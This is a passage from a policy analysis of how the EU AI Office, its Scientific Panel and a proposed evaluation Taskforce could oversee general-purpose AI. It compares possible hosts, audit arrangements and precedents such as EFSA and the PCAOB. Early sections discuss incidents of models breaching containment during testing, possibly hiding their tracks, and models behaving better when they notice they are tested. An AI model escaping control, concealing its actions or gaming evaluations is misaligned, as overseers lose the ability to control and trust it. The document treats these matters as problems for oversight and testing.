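After the meeting, Panel members contributed questions to the requests. According to Uuk, both companies were sent another round of questions in November about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made. The Panel's questions covered the same subjects, so they were probably part of that round.

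The European Commission describes the Panel as contributing to the AI Office's own requests, and does not mention a rapporteur asking for information with the support of 20 members. The Regulation's access rules cover only material that the Commission requested because a rapporteur asked it to. If members only suggested questions, those rules give them no right to read the answers, although the Office might choose to share them.

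In mid-November, the Panel's Chair and Vice-Chair met the Advisory Forum and then the AI Board to discuss how the bodies could work together. On 23 November the Panel held its second regular meeting, the first that members could attend in person. In the morning, the AI Office described its enforcement work and the subjects it wanted scientific advice on, and invited members to propose their own topics. The members spent the afternoon planning their first work on evaluations and on four areas of risk.

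By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

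The Panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert in this case or any other. The European Commission mentions none on its page about the Panel, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". The Panel may have issued an alert that was not published, since the Secretariat can withhold opinions that would reveal business secrets. An alert would have added little here, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and was asking questions. Alerts will be more useful for dangers that the Office has overlooked or dismissed.

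### What a Taskforce could have added

A Taskforce could have made the AI Office's questions more precise. The Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and the two companies might understand this differently. One might count only break-ins to outside systems, while the other counts every unauthorised attempt to reach the internet. The Taskforce could have defined a breach and asked for the number of test runs, since three breaches in 3,000 runs is a rate a thousand times higher than three in 3 million.

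The Taskforce could also have tested the UN experts' explanations. Its engineers could have built a sealed copy of the testing environment, closed the gap the model had used, told the model clearly to stay inside and watched what it did. If careless security were the full explanation, the model would usually have carried on with its task. If it had searched for another way out and hidden its tracks, that would have supported the more worrying explanation.

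Checking the companies' fixes would have taken more work. If a model makes no attempt to escape in *n* independent runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of attempts is about:

3 ÷ n

Even if the model makes no escape attempt in 300 test runs, it might still try to escape once in every 100 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an attempt, and even these would prove little if the model behaved better because it noticed it was being tested. A standing technical group with the right software could do such testing routinely.

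The Taskforce could not have settled the dispute about the research exemption, but it could have tested whether the models the companies sell in the EU behave the same way. If they did, the exemption would matter less. Testing unreleased models would have been harder, because the Taskforce would have needed the companies' cooperation or an appointment from the Commission.

### Where the dialogue would break down

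Confidentiality would probably cause the most trouble. Suppose a rapporteur reads OpenAI's logs and discovers that the Taskforce's containment test misses the route a model took. The test designers need to know this, but the rapporteur can't tell them because Article 13 forbids members to disclose confidential information from their work on the Panel. Saying only that the test has a gap would hardly help, and saying more could reveal confidential details.

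The Taskforce might have the same problem in reverse. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would give it their safety cases and incident reports, possibly under legally enforceable confidentiality agreements. Unless those agreements allowed it to share the material with the Panel, the Taskforce could know about a serious danger but be unable to show the Panel its evidence.

Careful drafting of the request could solve part of this. The rapporteur can use a company's files only for the purposes stated in the request, so it would be sensible to list improving tests, which is among the Panel's tasks, as one of them. The team could then write a general description of the weakness, perhaps as short as "test whether the model uses passwords it finds in old files", and the AI Office could remove any secrets before passing it on.

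Ties to AI companies would cause a different problem. A Taskforce within the Advisory Forum could include company employees, and even one without them might include auditors paid to test models. Panel members must be independent of providers, so it would make little sense to let people who are not independent join a discussion about an alert. An auditor whose main client is OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in discussing an alert about OpenAI, and so would an employee of a rival. Even if they said nothing in the discussion, a company could learn of the alert from them before the AI Office did.

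These people may still know more about a test than anyone else. They could explain it and answer questions at the start of a meeting, then leave before members discuss what to do. The European Commission's report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators could help the Panel decide who may stay.

Paskov and colleagues warn that transparency rules, conflict-of-interest checks and the need for consensus could slow the Taskforce down and make it harder to get information from experts. If every email between a Panel member and a test designer had to go through the Secretariat, the exchange would be very safe but too slow to be of much use in an emergency. Ordinary discussion of published tests needs few restrictions, so the strict rules could apply only to company files and planned alerts.

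### Arrangements that could work

**Shared members** would be the simplest link, but they would need limits. A Panel member who has read a company's files must not use them in the Taskforce's work, but might do so by accident. Someone who helped to build a test may also be reluctant to criticise it. It would therefore be better to keep shared members off the team that reads the files, and to choose a rapporteur who did not work on the test. The Panel could share five members, one for each area of its initial work, and still have 55 others to choose from for these roles.

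**A shared list of risks and tests** would probably do the most good for the least effort. It could start with a few rows like these, which are invented examples:

| Risk | What would worry the Panel | Current test | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model leaves its testing environment | A sealed network with several hidden exits | The model may notice that it is in a test |
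| Cyber risk | A model breaks into a well-defended network without help | 40 mock company networks | None of the networks resembles a hospital's |
| Harmful manipulation | A chatbot secretly steers users' opinions | None | Nobody has started work on a test |

Each row would also need a date and the name of someone responsible. The Panel could quickly see that it had no test for manipulation, and the Taskforce could see which tests no longer matched anybody's concerns. They could publish the list but withhold the test questions, so that companies could not train models on them.

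The Panel could use such a list even without a Taskforce, because it is planning its work on evaluations separately from its work on particular risks. Its evaluation and risk specialists could lose touch with each other, much as two separate bodies could.

**Regular joint meetings** should be small. The full Panel held only two regular meetings and one special meeting in its first six months, too few to be the main channel for dialogue. A monthly call between each risk team and the Taskforce's specialists would work better, with a short record shared with everyone else.

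The Panel can also hold formal hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence. At least three members must ask for a hearing, and the Chair can then have the Secretariat organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing would suit a general discussion of whether containment tests are any good, but not an undisclosed problem with one company's model.

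**Written questions with reasoned answers** would help most when the Panel is preparing advice. The Panel should ask questions the Taskforce can answer by testing, such as "In how many of 200 runs does the model use a password it has been told not to use?" rather than "Is this model safe?" The Taskforce could reply with the result, the margin of error, the method and anything that might have gone wrong. It should also say when a question is badly framed or when it cannot answer the question with its tests. If the Panel rejected an answer, it would explain why in writing so that the test designers knew what to fix.

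This would not work between the Panel and the AI Office unless the Office also gave reasons. The Panel's rules of procedure can set out how members prepare and vote on alerts, but they cannot force the Office to explain why it closed one, though the Office could promise to do so. Without an explanation, neither the Panel nor the Taskforce would know whether the evidence was weak, the risk seemed too small or the Office lacked staff.

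**Recorded dissent** would help the Office judge how certain the experts are. An alert that passes by 31 votes to 29 looks the same as a unanimous one unless the Panel records the vote and the minority's reasons. The Taskforce should also be able to add a note if it thinks the Panel has read too much into a result. A company might quote the dissent when it challenges a measure, which is a real drawback. But the Commission should answer serious objections in its decision anyway, and it is better to hear them early.

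A fast channel for urgent findings needs clear limits on what counts as urgent. Suppose the Taskforce runs 500 checks a year and 1% of them raise a false alarm. The Panel's Chair would get five mistaken urgent calls a year and might start to ignore them. Having a second person repeat each alarming check with different software would catch most of the false alarms, but would usually delay the call by a day or so.

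If the result held up, the Taskforce could call the Chair and the relevant risk team within 24 hours and send them the logs. It should inform the AI Office at the same time, because the Office can start questioning the company without waiting for 31 votes.

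## Who already does this work, and where could a Taskforce fit?

By December 2026, the AI Office or someone working for it was doing most of what Paskov and colleagues wanted a Taskforce to do. The main gaps are that nobody keeps a detailed public standard for evaluations up to date and nobody audits the AI Office's own tests. Several existing bodies could house a group that writes standards, but it is much harder to find one that could house a group that audits the Office.

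| Proposed duty | Who does it at the end of 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list of systemic risks current | The AI Office, by reviewing the Code of Practice; contractors, by modelling risks | A public list with yearly updates |
| Describe tests that would reveal each risk | Contractors, for five kinds of risk | A way for outside scientists to examine the tests |
| Publish and revise evaluation standards | The AI Office, in general terms | A detailed standard and someone to maintain it |
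| Say which evaluations should have no standard | Apparently nobody | Everything |
| Vet and approve outside evaluators | The AI Office, which is developing a scoring system | Formal approval and regular reviews |
| Audit companies' evaluations | The AI Office, case by case | Routine checks before and after release |
| Audit the AI Office's evaluations | Nobody | Everything |

### The AI Office's own staff

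The AI Office's technical team is growing slowly. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026. By late September the Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same group. If all 40 worked only on the five kinds of risk that the Office has hired contractors to study, there would be about eight people for each. But the Office also has to read companies' safety documents, write requests for information and prepare cases that will stand up in court.

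The New York Times found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving subject. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the Office's staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. That would mean adding 30 to 40 people a year. AI Founders expects the Office to act mostly on complaints until it grows.

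A bigger AI Office would need less help with testing, which weakens the case for a Taskforce as extra testing capacity. But the Office would also run more evaluations of its own, and someone would still have to check them.

### Contractors

The AI Office also pays for outside help. In its tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission looked for contractors to help it assess the risks of GPAI models. The contracts were worth €9 million in total, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software and cloud infrastructure to test how AI agents handle complex tasks. The 2024 paper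 suggested shared testing infrastructure as a possible complement to or substitute for a Taskforce.

The contractors' tasks vary somewhat by risk, but most resemble those in the Taskforce proposal. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, and propose thresholds for concern. They build new tests that only the Commission may use, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, run red-teaming and human uplift studies on request, and brief the Office on new models and incidents.

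FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the CBRN work for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three other organisations are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on harmful manipulation under another contract. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, is doing the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028. It is working with TNO, Algorithm Audit, other organisations, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

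€9 million does not buy many people. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives budgets of €1.8 million for CBRN, €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for manipulation, which leaves about €2.2 million for the other two contracts. Suppose a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads. The CBRN budget would then pay for:

€1,800,000 ÷ (3 × €150,000) = 4 people

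Those four would be spread across six organisations. If all six contracts last about three years, the whole programme pays for around 20 people, half as many as the AI Office's safety unit has. This is a useful but temporary addition. The CBRN and sociotechnical contracts both end around the turn of 2029, and unless the Commission renews them, the people who know how the tests work may move to other projects.

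The contractors help to set thresholds as well as build tests, and thresholds depend partly on how much risk people will accept. Four of the contracts cover the same risks as the Panel's first work, so the Panel could review the proposed thresholds before the AI Office relies on them.

The second is secrecy. Keeping tests private to the Commission stops companies from training models on the questions, but it also prevents other scientists from looking for mistakes. Researchers improved CORE-Bench, the test of AI agents discussed earlier, by going through its logs in detail. If a private test has a similar flaw, only the contractor and the Office could notice it. Letting a few Panel members examine each test under a duty of confidentiality would probably catch the worst errors without exposing the questions.

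### The Joint Research Centre and the Secretariat

The Joint Research Centre has already done some of the work that the AI Act gives to the Panel. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of experts from around the world who developed methods for deciding which models count as GPAI and which pose systemic risk. It worked closely with the AI Office and published six reports in October 2025. They cover:

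- the Act's thresholds for training compute;
- how to tell whether a model is general-purpose;
- when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one;
- how to identify high-impact capabilities;
- the role of safety benchmarks in assessing systemic risk;
- how a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, bears on systemic risk.

Most of these subjects belong to the two classification tasks that the 2024 paper kept for the Panel, outside the Taskforce's mandate. The Panel did not exist yet, so the Commission found other experts. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines on which companies have duties under the GPAI rules, well before the first Panel member took office.

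The pool was a time-limited project, and its reports will become outdated. A method for identifying high-impact capabilities in the models of early 2025 may not suit a model that can work unsupervised for days. The reports would be a good starting point for a Taskforce or Panel team whose job was to revise them every year.

The JRC provides the Panel's Secretariat together with the AI Office. The Secretariat's duties are mostly administrative, but they put JRC staff in regular contact with both the Panel and the Office. If the Secretariat had a few engineers, a rapporteur could ask them to repeat a suspicious test without arranging a contract first.

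### Who updates the standards?

For now, the Code of Practice is the closest thing the EU has to evaluation standards, and the AI Office maintains it. According to the European Commission, the Office will review the Code at least every two years and may also issue guidance on it. The first review is therefore due by July 2027, and in the two years before it, some benchmarks will go from nearly impossible to nearly solved. Paskov and colleagues wanted updates about once a year.

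A revised Code applies only to companies that accept it. The Commission will invite signatories to sign the new text, and any of them may withdraw. If a revision required much larger tests, for instance, some companies might prefer to show in another way that they comply with the Act. Guidance that explains the existing text avoids this problem, and the Office can issue it at any time.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets in detail the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses the legal text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. A similar study of what the Code means by "large enough sample sizes" would answer one of the questions left open since 2025. But such studies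 go out of date as soon as the methods change, and nobody has the job of revising them.

International guidance covers part of the gap. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published recommendations for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. They build on *NIST AI 800-2*, a guide from the American standards agency. The UK AISI also calls for uncertainty estimates and a separate description of each evaluation, which were agreed within an international network of institutes. Paskov and colleagues gave the Taskforce the secondary job of bringing different countries' standards closer together, and much of that work is now happening without it.

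These documents still leave companies a lot of freedom. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Suppose a company plans 500 test runs and stops after 200 because the results look good. Its report could be accurate in every detail and still mislead, because the company might have continued if the results had looked bad. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. A standing group would be well placed to maintain one.

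### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has made the most progress on vetting outside evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence from providers, which it discussed in a report that October. According to the European Commission, participants asked for clarifications of the scoring and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

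Independence caused difficulty because, under the Code, the provider chooses the outside evaluator and would normally pay it, which makes complete financial independence impossible. The most experienced evaluators are also likely to have gained their experience by working for AI companies.

The way the Office combines the two scores could therefore decide who gets work. In an invented example, evaluator A scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 4 for independence, while evaluator B scores 5 and 9. B ranks higher on a simple average (7 to 6.5), but A ranks higher if skill counts double (about 7.3 to 6.3). If the Office requires at least 5 on both, A is excluded. Any scoring system requires this choice, and it is worth asking people outside the Office to comment on it.

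The system also has a limited scope. The workshop was about the evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission said in its call for participants that it would not cover the requirements for Panel members or for the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. A score may help the Office judge whether a company chose its evaluator properly, but it is not an approval, and nothing so far suggests that a low score would bar an evaluator from the market, as the Taskforce could have done.

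The Office's Network of Evaluators is much looser than a list of approved firms. Its members are organisations and individuals who agreed to join when they took part in a workshop in December 2024 or April 2025. More than 70 organisations attended the first workshop, according to the European Commission, and the network includes research institutes, companies and government bodies. Interface, the think tank where one of the Taskforce paper's authors worked, has asked the AI Office for active oversight of the network and a clear accreditation scheme. It argues that companies will share sensitive information more readily with evaluators they can trust. The scoring system is a step towards accreditation, though the Office would still have to decide who renews or withdraws accreditation.

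### The Signatory Taskforce is a different body

The EU already has a GPAI taskforce, which could easily cause confusion. The AI Office chairs this Signatory Taskforce, whose members are companies that signed the Code of Practice. The Taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would instead consist of vetted independent researchers.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories have joined the Signatory Taskforce, though joining is optional.

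Its rules make it a forum for discussion. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, hear what the AI Office expects of them and discuss new research. They can collect views from outsiders and comment on draft guidance, but their comments do not replace public consultation. The Office must call a meeting at least once a year and can call more, on its own initiative or at the members' request. It publishes the list of members and short summaries of meetings, leaving out commercial secrets. Werner does not describe any power for the group to approve evaluators or audit anyone's tests.

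By July 2026 the Signatory Taskforce had met four times. At the fourth meeting, the AI Office explained how data on how people use a model after release can supplement the tests done before it, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The companies also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a provider may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The provider might want to respond by pushing ahead with more capable models. The Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper safeguards. The agenda also included copyright, particularly what companies must tell rights holders about the software that collects training data.

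These are sensible subjects for a regulator to discuss with companies, but the marginal-risk clauses show why such a group could not do the proposed Taskforce's job. Every company in the group would benefit from a generous exception, and each would be helping to write the standard for its own tests.

Werner notes that the Signatory Taskforce resembles the permanent taskforce of companies under the EU's code on disinformation. The precedent Paskov and colleagues cited for their own idea is another part of that code, in which companies commit to funding an independent body that vets researchers who want access to the companies' data. The AI Office has so far copied the companies' forum but not the independent body.

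### Four possible hosts

Paskov and colleagues preferred the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum to evaluators, AI companies or the formal standards organisations because both already had a legal basis and access to a wide range of experts. Since 2024, two other options have become more realistic. The Commission could put the Taskforce in the Panel's Secretariat or the JRC, or pay a contractor to run it.

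| Host | Independence from providers | Independence from the AI Office | Confidential material | Speed of hiring | New legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Strong | Moderate | Small teams only | Slow for new members | None for a group of members; a changed Implementing Regulation for outsiders |
| Sub-group of the Advisory Forum | Weak | Moderate to strong | Poor | Fast if existing members join | None |
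| Secretariat or JRC | Strong | Weak in the Secretariat, moderate in the JRC | Good | Fast for temporary experts | None |
| Contracted body | Depends on the contract | Weak | Good if the contract allows it | Slow tender, then fast | None |

The ratings are judgements based on the rules and on how long recent appointments took.

**The Panel** has the best protection against company influence, because every member must be independent of providers and declare their interests. Its weakness is time, since almost a year passed between the call for members and their appointment, and those members have other jobs. A group made up only of current members could start immediately but would add no capacity. The European Commission, which decides the number of members for each term in consultation with the AI Board, could enlarge the next Panel and fill the extra seats with engineers, but the next term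 does not start until mid-2028. If the extra people were not members, the ban on delegation would apply to their work, and the confidentiality rules would prevent them from seeing company files.

**The Advisory Forum** would be the easiest place to start. The Act lets it set up standing or temporary sub-groups, and it adopted its rules of procedure in November 2026. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, is a permanent member and cooperates formally with the International Organization for Standardization, so a good EU test standard could spread beyond Europe.

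But the Forum exists to represent interests, including commercial ones. One of its new co-chairs is an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI-powered analytics platform, according to the European Commission. That is proper for a forum of stakeholders, but it would be a serious problem in a group that audits evaluations, because companies would hesitate to show their logs to competitors and the public would doubt the results. A sub-group of the Forum could still collect comments on draft standards, including from engineers who know why a test fails in practice.

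**The Secretariat or the JRC** would suit a group that builds and maintains tests. Commission staff already work under confidentiality rules, and the expert pool shows that the JRC can bring in specialists quickly. Its experts were at work a month after the Act entered into force, 21 months before the Panel had members. The JRC is somewhat removed from the AI Office because it is a separate Commission service. In the Secretariat, the engineers would work alongside AI Office staff and might find it awkward to report that a test the Office favours is useless.

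**A contracted body** could pay the best salaries. The 2024 paper warned that a Taskforce might struggle to recruit because it could not match industry pay and might have long hiring procedures or strict limits on people with industry ties. A contractor can hire as it likes once it has won the contract, but winning it takes a while. The tender for technical assistance opened by early May 2025, and the sociotechnical team first met in January 2026.

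The contractor's independence would depend on the terms of the contract. An evaluator that earns most of its income from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them, so the Commission would need to exclude such firms or limit how much of this work they do. A strict exclusion would leave fewer bidders. The contractor would also have a reason to please the AI Office, which decides whether to hire it again.

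The JRC looks like the best of the four options for writing standards and building tests. The Panel could approve the standards and the Forum could comment on them without a change in the law. Putting the Taskforce in the Panel would be better if the Commission were willing to pay for more members, because the people who built the tests would then have the Panel's guarantees of independence.

### Who would audit the AI Office?

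Auditing the AI Office is harder, because each of the four hosts depends on the Commission in some way. The Panel relies on the Office for part of its Secretariat, the JRC is part of the Commission, and a contractor wants its contract renewed. The Forum's members probably depend on the Office least, since their own organisations employ them, but some of those organisations would like to see the Office's tests discredited. A host that is more independent of the Office is therefore exposed to more influence from the companies the Office regulates.

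A contractor's financial dependence on the AI Office can matter even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose a contractor receives €600,000 a year from the Office and discovers that the Office's main test of hacking ability gives the wrong answer for a tenth of models. The Office might be grateful to know. But if it were about to fine a company based on that test, the contractor's report would be embarrassing, and the company's lawyers would want to see it. A contractor with six employees to pay would be tempted to describe the flaw as minor and suggest an improvement for next year.

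The 2024 proposal has a second conflict, between the Taskforce's own duties. The Taskforce would write the standards, help design tests and then audit the results. If the AI Office followed a Taskforce standard and got a bad result, the Taskforce would have to decide whether the Office had made a mistake or the standard was wrong. It would then be judging its own work, which people rarely do well. Separate teams for standards and audits would reduce the problem, though both would still report to the same leadership.

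Other institutions can check the Office only indirectly. The Court of Justice can annul a decision, and the European Court of Auditors can examine how well the Office spends its money, but neither routinely reruns benchmarks. The closest thing to a technical audit was the evaluators' peer review in spring 2025, which the Commission did not plan to repeat.

A small audit could still be worthwhile. Suppose the Office runs 20 evaluations a year, four of which contain a serious flaw, and an outside laboratory repeats five chosen at random. If repeating a flawed evaluation always exposes the flaw, the chance of finding at least one is:

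1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72%

Repeating ten would raise the chance to about 96%. Real audits would miss some flaws, but the Office would have an incentive to keep good records because it would know that anyone might check its work.

The terms of the audit would matter more than the number of tests. Someone other than the AI Office should choose the sample, or the auditors might never see the doubtful cases. The auditors should not have built the tests themselves, and they would need the full logs, a budget fixed for several years and the right to publish their findings after removing confidential material. The Commission could grant most of this by contract, and might if it wanted its evaluations to survive a challenge in court. But it could decline to renew the contract after a critical report, and only legislation could fully protect the auditors from that.

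## What does experience with similar bodies show about the risks?

A separate technical body can serve a regulator well for decades, but it tends to be slow and needs secure funding. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has given the EU scientific advice since 2002, and users of that advice rate its science more highly than its speed. Paskov and colleagues cited a different body as their EU precedent, but the companies that promised to pay for it apparently never set it up.

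| Body | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who decides | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | Working groups of experts | A scientific panel | The Commission | Respected science, slow delivery |
| EU Ethics Advice Mechanism | A support project gathers evidence; the European Group on Ethics writes the advice | The Group | The Commission | Too new to judge |
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The Board's staff | The Board, with government approval for standards | The Board, subject to appeal | Serious faults in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 |
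| Vetting body for disinformation researchers | Researchers would have written proposals | The body would have approved them | The platforms would have released the data | Apparently never set up |

### Food safety

EFSA's structure is the closest to a Panel supported by a Taskforce. When someone asks whether a new sweetener is safe, for example, a working group of specialists drafts an opinion, one of EFSA's scientific panels amends and adopts it, and the Commission decides what to allow. EFSA's *External experts* explains that the agency forms working groups as questions come in and renews its panels every five years. Each panel has 11 to 21 members, according to Food Safety Magazine, and covers one field, so the people who vote on a draft usually know the subject.

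In 2025 EFSA closed 610 questions against a target of 613 and adopted 89% of its opinions on time, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). It spent €61.6 million on risk assessment, or about €101,000 per question, though the questions vary widely in size. In its annual survey, satisfaction was 78% for the rigour of its methods and 76% for its impartiality, while timeliness was among the lowest-rated areas.

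EFSA can meet most of its deadlines and still be slow, because the clock stops whenever it asks an applicant for more data. *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) looked at 292 applications to sell new kinds of food, which took an average of 2.56 years from submission to publication, although the law gives EFSA nine months for its assessment. EFSA replied that the study had underplayed the applicants' part in the delay (NutraIngredients, *Long delays in novel food approvals put Europe at risk*, 2025). Applicants accounted for 47% of the evaluation time and took an average of 130 days to answer each request. If that share holds for the whole 2.56 years, applicants took about 14 months and everyone else about 16.

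The AI Office's two-week limits for handling the Panel's requests could hide delays in the same way, because the Office could meet every deadline while Panel members waited for months.

Most of the evidence on EFSA comes from EFSA itself. The Commission was due to report on the agency's performance by 28 March 2026, according to EFSA (2024), but does not appear to have published the report.

### Ethics advice

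The EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism separates evidence from recommendations more strictly. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission on subjects such as AI and solar geoengineering. It has 15 members and a secretariat inside the Commission's research department, according to the Group's slides. A separate EU-funded project, SAEGE, reviews the literature, consults experts and writes evidence reports, according to its description on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The Group then writes and adopts the advice, and the Commission decides what to do with it.

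SAEGE's grant terms, in CORDIS's *Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics*, require it to offer "evidence-based options and conclusions, but not policy recommendations". A similar rule would suit a Taskforce. It could, for example, report that a model completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks, set out three possible responses with their likely effects, and leave the recommendation to the Panel. The Taskforce would still have some influence, because it could leave out an option.

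The Group had no standing support body until recently. Academia Europaea's *Defending democracy in Europe* describes how the Group asked a team in Cardiff to review the literature for its 2024 statement on democracy. SAEGE turns such one-off help into a regular service, but its grant lasts four years at most. The Commission awarded the grant without a call for proposals, which saved time but meant that nobody had to compete on quality. SAEGE also helps the Commission assess the impact of the advice, so it is partly evaluating its own work.

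Readers could easily take SAEGE's first horizon scan, a survey of emerging ethical issues, for the Group's view, because both bodies publish on the same website. SAEGE (2026) published the scan under its own name on 12 October 2026, and three days later the Group issued a separate statement about SAEGE's horizon scanning. That statement appears in the news list of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. If a Taskforce published anything the Panel had not yet considered, it would need to label it as such.

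### Auditing the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the paper's model for supervising outside evaluators, has far more power than an advisory body. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American auditors had largely policed one another. The PCAOB's staff draft auditing standards and its five board members vote on them, but the standards take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approves them.

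PCAOB staff also inspect auditing firms, every year for those with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the others. The PCAOB can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies, and the firm can appeal to the SEC. A Taskforce without legal powers could inspect evaluators only if they agreed, and could not fine or ban them.

The PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In these cases the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion, but the company's accounts were not necessarily wrong. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

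These figures could mean that supervision fails, since inspectors still find so many poor audits after two decades, or that it is badly needed, since without it nobody would know about them. The figures alone cannot settle the matter, because there is no comparable group of large American auditors that was not inspected. But they do suggest that a Taskforce should expect to find many bad evaluations, even from experienced firms.

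### The vetting body that companies promised

Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised the vetting body in Commitment 27 of the 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, formed a working group in 2023 to plan it. Twitter left the code that May, less than a year after signing. The remaining companies do not appear to have set up a permanent body.

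The EU gave the job to public authorities instead. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet researchers who want non-public data from the largest platforms. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. A platform that refuses a valid request now risks a fine, whereas under the voluntary code it risked little more than criticism.

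The disinformation code is a poor precedent for a Taskforce that relies on promises from AI companies. It suggests that even if the GPAI Code had included the paper's proposed promise to help "establish and sustain" the Taskforce, companies might have done little to fulfil it.

Company funding can, however, be compulsory. Vergnolle (2023), in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, proposed a group of about 30 independent experts, civil society organisations and officials to support enforcement of that law. The Commission would offer to compensate the experts from the supervisory fees that large platforms already have to pay. The PCAOB is also funded by compulsory fees, from listed companies and brokers. A company that dislikes a report can't stop paying such a fee. A similar fee on GPAI providers would probably need new legislation.

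### Recruitment and speed

Paskov and colleagues respond to the objection about recruitment by proposing good pay, flexible working and freedom to shape the jobs. EFSA's experience of recruitment is mixed. More than 1,500 scientists applied for its panels in 2023, and it appointed about 180 of them, according to Agroportal. But EUPHA, the European Public Health Association, told the Commission that EFSA still had trouble sustaining its recruitment of experts.

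AI specialists will probably be harder to attract than food scientists. Half of EFSA's new panel members came from government, public research institutes or national risk assessment bodies, and another 40% came from universities. Many of the best testers of AI models work for the companies that make them. The PCAOB dealt with a similar problem by paying high salaries, which exceeded $500,000 a year for ordinary board members in 2024. The Commission is unlikely to do that. Pay is therefore an obstacle to recruiting full-time engineers, but much less of one for part-time advisers, who gain prestige and keep their other jobs.

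Turnover can also slow a panel's work. EFSA closed 550 questions in 2024, about 10% fewer than in 2025, partly because it renewed its panels that July and the new members had to learn the work. EFSA renews its panels every five years, while the AI Panel's terms last two. If many members left after each term, the AI Panel could slow down more often. A Taskforce with permanent staff would help preserve what earlier members had learned.

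The evidence is strongest for the risk of slow procedure. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the auditing profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and it was still replacing some of them twenty years later. EFSA wants to cut the time it takes to answer a question by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027. Even if it succeeds, a novel food application that now takes 31 months would take about 25, long enough for an AI company to release what might be several generations of models.

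Paskov and colleagues would let the Taskforce design its own procedures from scratch, but this would help only with delays inside the Taskforce. At a board meeting in June 2026, EFSA (2026) recorded concerns about persistent bottlenecks involving applicants and national authorities, which EFSA cannot remove by changing its own rules. Three months earlier, board members had told EFSA (2026) that national bodies struggled to share its work because of paperwork, staff shortages, and unpredictable workloads and funding. A Taskforce whose members worked elsewhere would have the same trouble, and would need several months' notice of roughly how many tests it had to run.

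### Extra work and false reassurance

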